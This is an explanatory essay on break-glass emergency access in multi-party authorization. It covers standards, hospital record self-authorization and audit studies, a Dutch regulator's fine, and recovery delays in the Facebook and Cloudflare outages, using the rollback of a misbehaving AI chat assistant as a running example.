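# Break-Glass Emergency Access and Its Abuse in Multi-Party Security

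## What break-glass access is and why approval rules need it

Break-glass access is a prearranged way for one person to bypass a normal access or approval rule in an emergency, provided that the system records the use and someone else reviews it. Suppose an AI developer releases a new version of a chat assistant, and at 3 a.m. the on-call engineer sees that it is telling people with diabetes to skip their insulin. A rollback, which replaces a deployed model, prompt or configuration with an earlier approved version, would fix the problem in four minutes. But the company requires a second person to approve any change to the live model, and that colleague isn't answering the phone. Unless the company has set up break-glass access in advance, the engineer can't roll back the model until the colleague responds.

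The rule that delays the engineer is multi-party authorization, which requires at least one person other than the requester to approve a sensitive action. When several approvers or key holders must act together, the minimum number required is called the quorum. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the two-person form "dual authorization" or "two-person control" in its control catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. NIST says the purpose is to reduce the risk from insiders, meaning employees, contractors or executives who misuse legitimate access. The rule also catches honest mistakes by tired people. Anthropic calls its own version "two-party control" and uses it to protect model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model.

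Giving the engineer standing access, which is permission that stays in force whether or not it is currently needed, would solve the 3 a.m. problem but defeat most of the purpose of the approval rule. The engineer, or anyone who stole the engineer's laptop, could then change the model alone even when there was no emergency. Break-glass access also lets the engineer act alone at any time, but other people notice when it is used.

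The name recalls a fire alarm behind a small pane of glass. Anyone can break the pane quickly and without a key, but not in secret, because the break is loud and the pane stays broken until someone replaces it. Industrial engineers have a related word, "firecall", which is still defined in *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), a February draft from CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards.

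Adding approvers usefully reduces how often a company needs break-glass access, but it doesn't eliminate the need. If any one approver can say yes, and each answers within ten minutes on nine nights out of ten, an engineer with a single approver is stuck one night in ten. With three approvers, that falls to one night in a thousand, provided their absences are unrelated. In an emergency they may well be related, because one failure can take down chat, paging and login for all three. Adding approvers also gives an attacker who needs a second signature three people to trick instead of one.

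### The life of one emergency use

The company writes down in advance the conditions that justify emergency use, called the trigger. These might be, for example, that a live model is harming users and that no approver has answered a page within ten minutes. The invoker, the person who uses break-glass access, must state in writing which condition applies before proceeding. Software often cannot check whether the claim is true, but writing it down commits the invoker to a specific justification. Without a defined trigger, each person decides what counts as an emergency, deadlines start to look like emergencies, and reviewers have no standard for judging whether a use was justified.

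Next, the system has to establish who is acting. Authentication keeps strangers from using emergency access, and it has to work when the ordinary login does not, for instance with a hardware key in an office safe. An emergency login that relies on the same identity service as everything else will fail when that service does. A login that anyone on the team can use is also a mistake. NIST warns that shared accounts carry more risk because they lack accountability. If the team shares an emergency password, a reviewer can see when someone used it and which commands they ran, but not who they were.

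At 3 a.m. the engineer only needs to restore the last approved version. A well-drawn scope allows that and excludes deploying a new model, reading the weights and editing the logs. This limits what a mistake can break and what a thief can take. If the company grants full administrator rights instead, even the smallest emergency gives the engineer access to every system. However, an unforeseen emergency may require a permission that the designers left out. A company worried about this can prepare a second, broader form of emergency access, with more people watching its use.

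As soon as someone invokes emergency access, an independent alert should go to people whom the invoker can neither silence nor direct, so that the access can't be used unnoticed. A log alone does much less, because an insider may have a whole weekend to act before anyone reads it on Monday. Alerting the invoker's own staff also does little good if the invoker is a vice president who can tell them to ignore it. At least one recipient needs the power to cut off the access if the alert is to do more than inform.

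The log needs similar protection. NIST's controls for audit records include storage on a separate physical system and dual authorization. CENELEC's draft, however, has an optional enhancement that lets an authorized user switch off security logging. There may be good reasons for such a switch, but if a company gives it to the same people who are allowed to break the glass, they can act alone without being logged, and logging was the condition for letting them act alone.

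The access should then be time-limited, meaning that the system withdraws it automatically after a set period, perhaps an hour here. The invoker can ask again, which sets off the alert again. This keeps emergency permission from becoming standing access because someone forgot to revoke it. However, NIST notes that when an administrator removes a user from a group, the user may keep access to an object until the next attempt to open it. Expiry should therefore end the invoker's open session as well as change the permission setting.

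On Friday, someone other than the invoker conducts an after-the-fact review, checking whether the emergency use was justified and what the invoker did. The reviewer compares the stated reason with the written conditions, and the commands with the stated reason. For example, a rollback at 3:04 fits the stated reason, but a large file transfer at 3:20 doesn't. If nobody reviews emergency uses, people learn that the alert has no consequences, and both malicious insiders and honest colleagues in a hurry will use break-glass access when they shouldn't. Review can also reveal problems with the ordinary approval process, which may matter more often than abuse. Four justified uses in a month usually mean that the process is too slow.

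Last, the company restores the emergency access for next time. If the engineer opened an envelope and read a password, the company changes the password, seals the new one and tests that it works. If nobody changes the password, everyone who handled it can still use it, and after a few emergencies nobody can list who those people are. Without the test, the next engineer on call may open the envelope and find a password that no longer works.

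### From preventing misuse to detecting it

Multi-party authorization stops a bad action before it happens, whereas break-glass access lets the action through and relies on people finding out soon afterwards whether it was bad. The case for this large concession starts from the risks of not granting access, which Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, complained that security systems rarely account for. He described an "optimistic" access control system that treats accesses as legitimate and lets administrators audit and recover the system when they were not. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, similarly argued that too little access amounts to a denial of service against people doing their jobs, while too much invites breaches.

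Optimistic security of this kind makes sense only if someone can undo the harm or fear of discovery deters people from causing it. Recovery is already part of Povey's description. Deterrence is less reliable because it requires that the company can identify the invoker and that the invoker has something to lose. That is true of an employee with a mortgage and a career, but not of a thief with a stolen hardware key, whose actions are logged under the victim's name, or of someone who plans to be in another country by the time of the review.

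The 3 a.m. rollback meets the condition fairly well. If the engineer misread the reports and the new version was fine, the company can restore it in the morning, and users will have spent a few hours with an older assistant. But if the older version lacked a safeguard, a user might have received a dangerous answer in those hours, and restoring the new version would not undo that. A sensible emergency path therefore allows rollback only to earlier versions that the company still approves.

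Copying a secret fails the condition. Someone who copies model weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copy. Limiting access to one hour doesn't help if the transfer takes twenty minutes. A later review can establish what happened, which is useful to the police, but it can't undo the loss. Stolen weights are a worse problem than a stolen password, which a company can change so that the old one stops working. The weights keep working even if the developer trains a better model. The argument for letting one person perform a rollback therefore gives almost no support to letting one person export weights. If a single emergency role permits both, its justification comes from the rollback, which is harmless.

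### What the standards require

The current NIST control on dual authorization, AC-3(2) in Special Publication 800-53 Revision 5, does not exempt safety emergencies from two-person approval, although it is common to read that the standards do. NIST tells organizations to consider the risk of dual authorization when immediate responses are necessary for public and environmental safety, and separately to consider rotating the duty among people to make collusion harder. Under an older wording, apparently from the previous revision, organizations "do not require" dual authorization in those situations. That wording survives in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, a reference page from a security software company. A company can still decide that one person may act, but it has to make that decision itself and can't cite the current standard as an exemption.

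AC-3(10), on audited override, is the provision closest to break-glass access. It calls for an override of automated access controls under conditions and by roles that the organization defines. NIST says an override may be needed, for example, when there is a threat to human life or an event that threatens the organization's ability to carry out critical missions or business functions. An assistant that gives lethal advice about insulin plausibly qualifies, while a late product launch does not. But an organization could define the conditions as "any urgent need" and the roles as "any administrator" and still have an audited override on paper. The provision calls for an audit trail and refers to a separate control for reviewing audit records, but it does not call for an alert to people the invoker does not control.

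AC-2(2) requires the system to remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts automatically after a period that the organization sets for each type. NIST's reason is that the timing should not depend on the system administrator's convenience. An emergency account here is one that administrators create quickly in response to a crisis, possibly bypassing the normal authorization process. NIST also lists emergency accounts among the types that organizations may wish to prohibit because of the added risk.

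NIST distinguishes emergency accounts from "accounts of last resort", which are rarely used logins for special tasks or for times when the network is down. Accounts of last resort stay available and have no automatic removal date. The password in the sealed envelope normally belongs to one of these, because an account that expired every month would be useless in an emergency. The automatic expiry in AC-2(2) therefore does not apply to the classic form of break-glass access, and the company has to end the session and replace the credential by some other means.

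Industrial plants treat emergency access as a safety issue because a delay can cause an explosion. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (IEC 62443-3-3, 2013), the standard for their control systems, begins with the principle that security measures should not be able to cause the loss of essential functions, including emergency procedures. It adds that ordinary office security measures, as often deployed, can cause such a loss. Its authorization requirement includes a supervisor override at the third and fourth of its four security levels and dual approval at the fourth, so a system at the top level has to support both.

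CENELEC's draft explains the two provisions most fully. It would amend the companion standard for individual components and is not yet in force. The draft describes the override as controlled, audited and manual, and it lasts for a configurable time or sequence of events. A supervisor uses it to let an operator react quickly without logging out and back in with higher privileges. Because this can involve two people, it is a milder measure than letting one engineer decide alone.

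In the same draft, dual approval covers actions that could seriously affect essential functions, such as changing the set point of a critical process (for example, the temperature or pressure a controller maintains). It typically does not cover an emergency shutdown. This split is sensible, and a rollback is more like a shutdown than a set-point change, provided the earlier version really is safer.

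### Four ways the path fails

Sometimes the emergency path is unavailable when people need it because the company never built one, built one that depends on the system that has just failed, or let the credential lapse. Nothing looks wrong beforehand, and a company without an emergency path may even look stricter than other companies. During the outage, people improvise by sharing passwords or working around their own controls, without the records that a prepared path would have produced.

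More often, people probably use the break-glass path for convenience. For example, an engineer wants to make a small, correct change on a Friday, and the approver is slow. One such use may do no harm, but after thirty, the people who receive the alerts stop reading them, and multi-party authorization has become optional without anyone deciding it should be. Discipline helps a little, but faster ordinary approval helps more because it removes the reason to bypass it.

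The approval rule existed to prevent abuse by an insider or a thief, and this failure calls for different defences. An insider knows the written conditions and can wait for a genuine emergency or cause a small one. A thief with the right credential passes authentication. Review after the fact comes too late if the aim was to copy something, so defence depends mainly on a narrow scope and an alert that reaches someone able to intervene within minutes. Executives are especially hard to guard against because they may be able to direct the people who would otherwise stop them. Measures against abuse also make the first failure more likely, since each condition or safe that obstructs a thief also obstructs the engineer.

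Sometimes nobody revokes the emergency access after an engineer uses it to fix a real emergency. This can happen without bad intent from anyone at the company, and it produces no further alert if the alert fires only when someone breaks the glass. The company then has standing access that it does not know about, and an attacker who takes over the engineer's account months later also gets the emergency powers.

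## Emergency access to hospital records

Most electronic health record systems let clinicians open a patient's record in an emergency without the usual authorization, according to *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021). Hospitals call this "breaking the glass" or self-authorization. The second name is more exact, because clinicians approve their own access without needing anyone else's agreement.

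Hospital staff may ordinarily open the records of patients they are treating. Software has to infer who those patients are from details such as a nurse's ward or a doctor's department, and it can easily get this wrong. For example, a cardiologist called to a surgical ward at night may have no recorded connection with the patient who has just collapsed. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), attributes the difficulty to care often being unpredictable and hard to fit to strict rules, and concludes that clinicians need to be able to bypass access control in a crisis. Requiring a second person's approval wouldn't help much, because the people who know that the cardiologist was called are busy at the bedside.

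If the system wrongly refuses access, the patient may die, which is why, as Yeng and colleagues explain, hospitals often give staff such broad access. If it wrongly allows access, someone reads a record they had no legitimate reason to read. That harm is usually smaller, but it can't be undone, so hospitals depend on staff expecting to be caught if they misuse their access.

In the United States, the security rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy statute, requires hospitals and other covered organizations to establish, and implement as needed, procedures for "obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency" (45 CFR 164.312(a)(2)(ii)). Each organization chooses its own method. A break-glass screen is one way to comply, and a written procedure for reaching records during a power cut may be another. The provision's only limit on how much a clinician may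 see is the word "necessary", and it doesn't itself require a second approver, an alert or a review.

### What the clinician sees and what the system records

*Federated Privileged Identity Management for Break-the-Glass* (Preuveneers and Joosen, 2014) reproduces an example of a break-glass warning screen. Its headline is "You are about to override patient security!", and it warns that the system will log all subsequent actions and flag them as exceptions. The screen has boxes for a user name, a password and the reason for access. Asking for the password again ties the override to one person, which matters on a ward where a colleague may have left a session open. A meaningful reason is harder to enforce, since the software may check only that the box isn't empty.

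Follow-up after emergency access varies. *Myth or fact?* (Henry, 2025), written for the American Medical Association (AMA), describes an arrangement in which a designated security or compliance employee tracks each access to the protected record. Norwegian guidance, *Fact sheet 14*, allows organizations to let authorized users grant themselves access, but the user has to document the justification and the organization has to follow up each incident as a nonconformity, meaning a departure from the normal rules that someone must account for. On paper this is strict after-the-fact review, since organizations can't review only a sample of incidents.

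The rules also differ on whether a patient can refuse emergency access in advance. Under the Norwegian guidance, staff may open information that the patient has blocked if concern for the patient's life and health justifies it. In the Belgian workflow that Preuveneers and Joosen describe, a patient can opt out of break-glass access after a warning that the refusal also applies in a real emergency. The Belgian arrangement respects the patient's choice more fully, but an unconscious patient can't reverse that choice.

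A hospital's access log can be very detailed and still not show whether an access was justified. Yeng and colleagues built a simulated hospital log, based partly on Norwegian security requirements, with 21 fields for each access. These include the start and end times, the employee's role and department, the patient, the computer, and whether the employee created, read, updated or deleted something. The log also has a field for the reason for access, but it is optional. In the published detection methods they reviewed, the employee's identity appeared as an input 13 times and the reason only once.

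### When half the records are exceptions

Break-glass access stays exceptional only if ordinary permissions cover routine work. Preuveneers and Joosen describe a case where they don't. Belgian family doctors take turns at an out-of-hours centre, each serving one day every eight weeks, and lose access to the records when they are no longer on call there. If the patient's own doctor later wants to discuss the visit, the doctor who wrote the report has to break the glass to read it. That discussion is a normal part of the job that the access rule failed to cover, so the override is neither an emergency nor abuse.

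In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) studied the access logs of an electronic patient record system used across a whole hospital system, where staff relied heavily on break-glass access. They found its use too frequent and widespread to consider it an exception. The log was also too large to audit for misuse, and the reasons staff entered were often uninformative.

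The figures usually cited for the study leave it unclear how many staff authorized themselves. Yeng and colleagues cite it for the finding that staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records through self-authorization. They put the staff at 12,298, "representing approximately 45% of the users". If 12,298 people authorized themselves, the system had about 27,000 users. If 12,298 was the total number of users, only about 5,500 authorized themselves. On either reading, nearly half the users used a practice that the designers meant for emergencies. Yeng and colleagues also don't give the period that the log covers.

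Reviewing these accesses would take about 4,200 hours if each of the 50,000 records had only one exceptional access, the fewest possible, and a reviewer needed five minutes to establish whether the employee had a reason to open the record. The hospital would need two or three full-time reviewers if the log covers a year, or about 28 if it covers a month. Five minutes is optimistic when the stated reason is a single word and the reviewer has to telephone the ward. At fifteen minutes each, the hours and the number of reviewers would triple.

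Sampling takes less work but catches very little. If one in a thousand of these accesses is improper, the log contains 50 improper ones, and a random sample of 2% will contain one of them on average. Checking the sample takes a reviewer about two working weeks. An employee who looks up a neighbour once has a 98% chance of not being in the sample, so sampling is a weak deterrent. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a simulation study from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, similarly found that a complete audit of such logs was unfeasible at a large hospital and that checking even a few percent of the entries was a very large job.

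Overuse of emergency access can defeat review without anyone intending it. Each routine exception adds a harmless entry that somebody has to rule out, so reviewers fall behind. Staff notice that nobody asks about their reasons and have less incentive to write informative ones, which makes the next review even slower.

Software might do some of the sifting. Yeng and colleagues simulated a year of logs for a hospital with 53 employees. Of the 281,886 accesses, 7,647 imitated honest break-glass use and 1,145 imitated attackers using stolen credentials. The researchers grouped the accesses by employee and day, then trained nine standard machine-learning methods to pick out the malicious days. The best method overall caught 88% of them in the test data. Its reported precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.997. That figure is hard to understand because the test data held only 101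 malicious days, so a single false alarm would have brought the precision below 0.99.

A larger worry is that the software learned to recognize simulated attackers who opened more records than honest staff and often ignored the hospital's usual workflow. An employee who looks up one neighbour during a normal shift may do neither. The result is some evidence that software can find a thief harvesting records, provided real logs resemble the simulated ones, but weak evidence that it can find staff who look up people they know out of curiosity.

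Reducing the number of exceptions would help more. The university's simulation compared role-based access, where permissions follow from a person's job, with decision-based access, where they follow from decisions about a patient's treatment. With decision-based access, a request for a cardiologist's opinion could itself open the record to the cardiologist. The researchers expected the change to ease the audit problem and save much of the time that staff spend unblocking information they need every day. Rostad's thesis likewise recommends that access follow the process of care. The drawback is that some accesses that used to trigger a warning become routine, so a false referral would open a record without one.

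### A warning by email

A hospital with too few reviewers can have software contact the employee directly. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a test of this at a large academic medical center. Between January and July 2018, the center's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened, without permission, the records of patients they weren't treating. On the night they were flagged, 219 of them received an email saying that the center had identified them as having opened a record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorized access is a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

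Only 4 of the employees warned by an automatic email (2%) accessed records without authorization again during the trial, compared with 90 of the unwarned employees (40%). Those 90 made 326 further unauthorized accesses, more than a quarter of them within ten days of the first. The center postponed all discipline until the trial ended, so punishment doesn't explain the difference.

The paper describes the trial as nonrandomized but also says that the center randomly selected the employees who received the warning. If someone instead chose whom to warn, the two groups may have differed from the start, although the choice would have to be very lopsided to produce 2% against 40%. The methods section also contains a sentence about comparing Medicaid costs at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, which seems to belong to a different study. Culbertson worked at Protenus, which sells software for monitoring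 access to patient records, so he had a commercial interest in the result. These problems don't make the finding false, but a replication by people without that interest would be useful.

The email evidently stopped employees from going back to the same patient's record, but the trial gives little idea of whether a warning makes them more careful with other patients' records. Of the 326 repeats among unwarned employees, only 13 involved a different patient from the first time. The other 313 involved the same patient, as did all four repeats among warned employees. These employees may have been keeping an eye on a relative, a former partner or a colleague. The center forbids staff to open the records of family members, coworkers and friends without prior written authorization.

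The 95% reduction that Jiang and colleagues report is for unauthorized access in general, and their study did not separate out break-glass use. Someone who has just typed a reason into a warning screen already knows that the system is recording, so an email may surprise them less. I would guess that emails have a smaller effect on break-glass abuse.

The trial depended on a manageable number of flags. It flagged 444 employees over seven months, about two a day, and the center later verified that all the accesses were real breaches. At the hospital that Rostad and Edsberg studied, flagging everyone outside the patient's usual team would have sent accusing emails to thousands of people doing their jobs, who would soon have stopped reading them.

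### The Haga Hospital fine

On 4 April 2018, HagaZiekenhuis (Haga Hospital) in The Hague reported a data breach to the Dutch data protection authority, according to the Dutch health-technology news site SmartHealth (2019). The law firm VBK wrote in its summary, *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens legt eerste boete onder de AVG op aan HagaZiekenhuis* (2019), that 85 employees had opened the medical record of one well-known person. The regulator concluded that dozens of them had no need to open it.

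The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, sent the hospital questions on 12 October 2018. On 31 October, four of the regulator's staff visited the hospital, examined the record system and took statements. Their inquiry focused on the hospital's safeguards more than on the 85 individuals. It covered how users logged in, what they had permission to see, what the system logged, whether anyone checked the logs and how well hospital staff knew the rules.

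The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019), dated 18 June, fined the hospital €460,000. Since January 2018, the hospital had failed to require two-factor authentication, in which a user proves their identity in two ways, such as a password and a staff card. It had also failed to review its logs regularly. The fine was the regulator's first under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Enforcement Tracker, a database of such fines, records that the regulator also ordered the hospital to improve by 2 October 2019 or pay €100,000 every two weeks, up to €300,000.

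Computable, a Dutch computing magazine, reported that the hospital objected that the fine for weak controls was far too high and promised to make the improvements in time. In 2021 a court reduced the fine by about a quarter, to €350,000, according to Enforcement Tracker.

Both failings matter for emergency access, even though the case concerned staff access more broadly. If a password is enough to log in, an employee can use a colleague's, and the log will then name the wrong person. If nobody reviews the log, even accurate entries won't expose misuse. In November 2020 the regulator fined a second hospital, OLVG in Amsterdam, €440,000 for similar failings (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete*, 2020), so it evidently regarded these as standing duties. Dutch hospitals are legally required to review their access logs as well as keep them.

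Regular review can catch some misuse without judging every access. When eighty-five employees opened one record, a weekly list of the records opened by the most staff would probably have shown it near the top. Someone could check such a list in an hour. The list would miss an employee who looks up a single neighbour, which the Danish system handles better.

Patients in Denmark receive a letter if a general practitioner or specialist who has no treatment relation with them opens their record, according to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data*, a comparison of Denmark, Estonia and Australia. The system infers treatment relations from hospital admissions, payments to general practitioners and referrals to specialists. Patients can also read the access log, and auditors check a random sample of it. They detect a small number of abuses each year, a few of which are serious enough to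 lead to a sentence.

A letter to the patient is a good independent alert in one respect, because the doctor who opened the record has no authority over the patient. The patient may also recognize the doctor as an ex-husband, which a compliance officer wouldn't guess from the log. But the letter comes after the doctor has read the record, and a patient who was unconscious at the time can't say who was in the room. The hospital also needs accurate treatment data, or patients will receive letters about doctors who were treating them.

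### Which records should carry the prompt

Some American health systems put a break-glass prompt on the records of all their employees, and sometimes those of employees' close relatives, because colleagues are likely to be curious about these records. Henry reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) argues against doing this automatically, because HIPAA's privacy rule doesn't require it and the extra steps take clinicians' time away from patients. The AMA says a hospital can instead add the prompt for employees who ask for it. It accepts that HIPAA requires reasonable steps to limit access to every patient's records, and it sees a use for prompts when someone outside the organization, such as a doctor in another hospital's emergency department, wants a restricted record.

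The AMA represents the people who have to click through the prompts, and Henry doesn't measure how much time they lose. Still, the Norwegian logs support the AMA's position, though the AMA doesn't mention this. Staff who see a prompt all day get used to dismissing it, and every dismissal adds to the backlog of records that reviewers can't get through. The trial by Jiang and colleagues also supports the AMA's position, since monitoring and a quick email reduced repeat snooping without interrupting honest staff beforehand.

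But asking patients to request protection helps only those who know the option exists and think of it before they fall ill. Someone who first appears in the news on Monday may be in hospital by Tuesday with no prompt on their record. An employee may also prefer not to tell the employer's privacy office that their file contains something to protect. A hospital could partly address this by adding the prompt itself when a patient becomes newsworthy, and by monitoring every record, with or without a prompt. That seems to me a better use of reviewers' time than a universal prompt.

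Whatever the hospital decides about prompts, it can also limit what a clinician gets after breaking the glass. Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, propose releasing only the information relevant to the emergency. In their design, an ordinary request names the record or episode of care that the clinician wants to see. An emergency request has no such target. It contains, in their notation,

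⟨Emergency, Requester, PatientIDClaim, bioObs, ts⟩

where PatientIDClaim is a claim about the patient's identity backed by a biometric, bioObs is a set of measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and ts is the time of the request. The system infers the patient's condition from the measurements and releases a "Clinical Brief" limited to what is relevant to that condition.

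This replaces the typed reason with evidence that software can check. A curious colleague can type "urgent treatment", but can't easily supply an absent patient's fingerprint and a reading of falling blood oxygen. Releasing only a narrow part of the record also protects the patient from a clinician who is treating a real emergency but wants to read the psychiatric notes for unrelated reasons.

But measurements don't reveal every emergency. Someone who has taken a dangerous overdose of paracetamol can have a normal pulse and blood pressure for hours. A designer also can't foresee everything that might matter, since an old note about a reaction to an anaesthetic could be decisive in an occasional emergency even if it is irrelevant to most. The Belgian doctor, at least, wouldn't need the emergency route to reread their own report, because the framework separately guarantees doctors access to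 records they wrote.

Muslim and Grégoire tested the design in simulation with synthetic data. It withheld most of the irrelevant parts of the record and kept the clinically essential ones. That is encouraging, but in a simulation the researchers decide in advance what counts as essential. A hospital would still need a way to open the full record when the brief left something out, and if that happened often, staff would open the full record routinely.

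## Outages at Facebook and Cloudflare in which access controls slowed recovery

Hospital staff could nearly always get past the access rule, and many did so too often. In the outages at Facebook in 2021 and Cloudflare in 2025, by contrast, engineers were authorized to repair their systems, but the failure had also cut off the logins, networks and tools they needed. A login service that is down blocks authorized engineers as well as intruders. The main argument for building an emergency path in advance is that, without one, an outage can lock out the only people who could end it.

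### Facebook, 4 October 2021

Facebook's data centers are connected by a private network that the company calls its backbone. On October 4, 2021, during routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity instead took down all of its connections, according to *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (Facebook, 2021), an engineering post published the next day. Facebook's tool for auditing such commands should have stopped this one, but a bug in the tool let it through.

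The audit tool did in software roughly what a second approver does. Facebook hasn't said whether a person also reviewed the command. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that it was still unclear exactly what the command, the tool and the bug were, and a company spokesman had nothing to add. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether a human approver would have caught the mistake.

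The loss of the backbone then caused a second failure. DNS turns a name such as facebook.com into a numerical address. Facebook's DNS servers stop advertising their location to the rest of the internet when they can't reach the data centers, because that usually means the local connection is faulty. With the backbone gone, they all stopped advertising, so nobody could find them even though they were still running.

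Engineers couldn't use their usual remote access to the data centers. The out-of-band network, a separate connection for managing equipment when the main one fails, was also down, and Facebook didn't explain why. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools that engineers use to investigate outages. Facebook had to send people to the data centers, which it had designed to be hard to enter. The routers there are hard to modify even with physical access. It took extra time to activate the "secure access protocols" that let staff enter and work on the servers. Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage* adds that the card-key system had stopped working, but Facebook's posts don't mention this.

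The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a talk by an engineer at Meta, Facebook's parent company. Facebook acknowledged that its protections against intruders had slowed the recovery. It concluded in its post, "I believe a tradeoff like this is worth it", referring to better security every day in exchange for a slower recovery from a hopefully rare event.

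That is a reasonable defence of locked buildings and tamper-resistant routers, since an intruder might try to get past them on any day. But Facebook didn't publish how much of the six hours was spent getting in rather than on travel, diagnosis and restarting, so outsiders can't check how much the access controls delayed recovery. The defence also doesn't cover the out-of-band network, which was supposed to survive this kind of failure. And the harm from six hours without Facebook is different from the harm from an assistant spending six hours telling people with diabetes to skip their insulin.

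### Cloudflare in 2019 and 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up delivery and filtering out attacks. It protects its internal tools with the products it sells, including a login service called Access. In July 2019 a faulty firewall rule overloaded its servers worldwide, and Access went down too. In *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, Graham-Cumming (2019) recounts that at 14:02 his colleagues proposed switching off the firewall component everywhere, then found that they couldn't log in to the control panel. They had to reach internal services through a bypass that they rarely used and weren't well trained on. A colleague switched the component off at 14:07, and traffic recovered by 14:09.

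The lockout accounted for at most five minutes of a 27-minute outage, but the delay could have been much longer without the bypass. Cloudflare also found that some staff had lost access because a security feature disables the credentials of people who don't use the control panel often. Removing unused permissions is normally a good defence against standing access. However, people rarely use emergency access, so a rule like this will remove it unless the company makes an exception or has people practise using it.

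Cloudflare had the same trouble six years later. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the first of two outages to a change in database permissions meant to control access more finely. The change caused duplicate rows in the results of a query that builds a file for the bot-detection software on every server. The duplicates pushed the file past the software's limit of 200 entries, and the software crashed, interrupting much of the network's traffic.

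Most people who tried to log in through Access before 13:05 (all times are UTC) got an error page, while those who had already logged in could keep working. Customers also had trouble logging in to Cloudflare's dashboard, because its login page uses Turnstile, the company's check that a visitor is human, and Turnstile was down. At 13:05 engineers used internal bypasses to switch Access to an older version of the traffic software, where the fault did less damage. They restored an earlier version of the file at 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. A backlog of login attempts then overwhelmed the dashboard until about 15:30, so some customers still couldn't get in after the main repair.

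The second outage, on 5 December, began when engineers used an emergency control, a kill switch designed to disable misbehaving rules quickly. Cloudflare (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* that they wanted to turn off an internal testing tool that didn't support a security update. They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had ever applied the switch to this type of rule, and doing so triggered an old bug. The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The testing tool had no effect on customers, so there was no need to disable it worldwide within seconds.

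Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan to prevent further outages, reported that in both incidents the company's security systems had kept staff from tools they needed for the repair. It didn't say how long this delayed the repair. In November, engineers first suspected an attack and weren't confident of the real cause until 13:37. Diagnosis probably took longer than getting access, although the blocked tools may have slowed diagnosis too.

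Cloudflare's break-glass procedures let only certain people raise their privileges during a severe incident. The company promised to review all these procedures, remove circular dependencies or make them quick to bypass, and hold training exercises more often.

### How one failure stops every approver

In a circular dependency, the tool needed for a repair depends on the system that is down. OpenAI had this problem in December 2024, when a fault overloaded the control plane of Kubernetes, the software that manages programs across its servers. Engineers needed the control plane to fix the fault. *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024), a post on Surfing Complexity, a blog about software failures, compares this with Facebook's outage. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no mechanism to guarantee access under such load, and promised to build break-glass mechanisms that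 would work in any circumstances.

Approval rules add more parts that can fail. Suppose the engineer in the 3 a.m. example needs any one of three colleagues to approve a rollback. The request passes along a chain in which each part needs the one before it:

network → login → chat → approver → deployment tool

Everyone logs in over the network and uses that login to access the company chat, where they ask an approver for a rollback. Once someone approves it, the deployment tool performs the rollback.

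| What fails | Who can still approve | What the engineer needs |
|---|---|---|
| One approver doesn't answer | The other two | Another approver |
| Chat | Nobody, until the engineer telephones | Phone numbers stored outside the chat |
| Login | Only people who are already logged in | A credential that works without the login service |
| Network | Nobody | A separate network, or someone on site |
| Deployment tool | All three, but to no effect | Another way to make the change |

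A network, login or chat failure can stop all three approvers at once, and it would stop a fourth approver too.

Permission to skip approval would help the engineer if the chat system were down or the approver were asleep. It wouldn't help if the login system, network or deployment tool were broken, because the engineer still couldn't reach the model. Staff at Facebook and Cloudflare couldn't get into the systems they needed, and neither company reported that a missing second approval delayed its repair. The outages are therefore good evidence for an independent route to critical systems, but only indirect evidence for letting one person act alone.

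The chain becomes a loop if the login service runs on the servers that the rollback is meant to repair. A bad release then takes down both, and nobody can log in to withdraw it. The company has to break the loop before an outage, for example with a credential that a separate machine can check.

Logging can depend on the failed system too. Cloudflare (2025) reports in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* that some remote sessions on its platform failed to save their command logs because logging relied on a storage service that was down. If that happens during emergency access, the invoker acts alone and leaves no record. A company therefore needs to keep logging and alerts, as well as login, independent of the systems under repair.

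### What Cloudflare had changed by May 2026

Cloudflare announced in *Code Orange* (2026), dated 1 May, that the work was complete. Previously, only a handful of people could use its break-glass paths, which reached few tools. Cloudflare audited the tools that staff need to observe, debug and change its systems, then built backup ways of authorizing staff for 18 key services. It also began releasing most configuration changes in stages, with software that monitors each stage and reverses changes that cause trouble. A bad file like the one in November should now reach only a small share of traffic.

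Automatic rollback makes emergency access less necessary, since it needs no engineer, approver or login. When Atlassian, which makes workplace software, untangled its own dependencies, it went further and changed the architecture of its systems, on the principle of minimizing break-glass solutions. Changing the architecture is better where a company can do it, because a thief could use any backup path to get in. But Cloudflare expects to keep dealing with circular dependencies as it launches new software. Automatic rollback also works only for faults that the monitoring can detect, so it could miss a chat assistant that gives lethal advice while its servers appear to be working normally.

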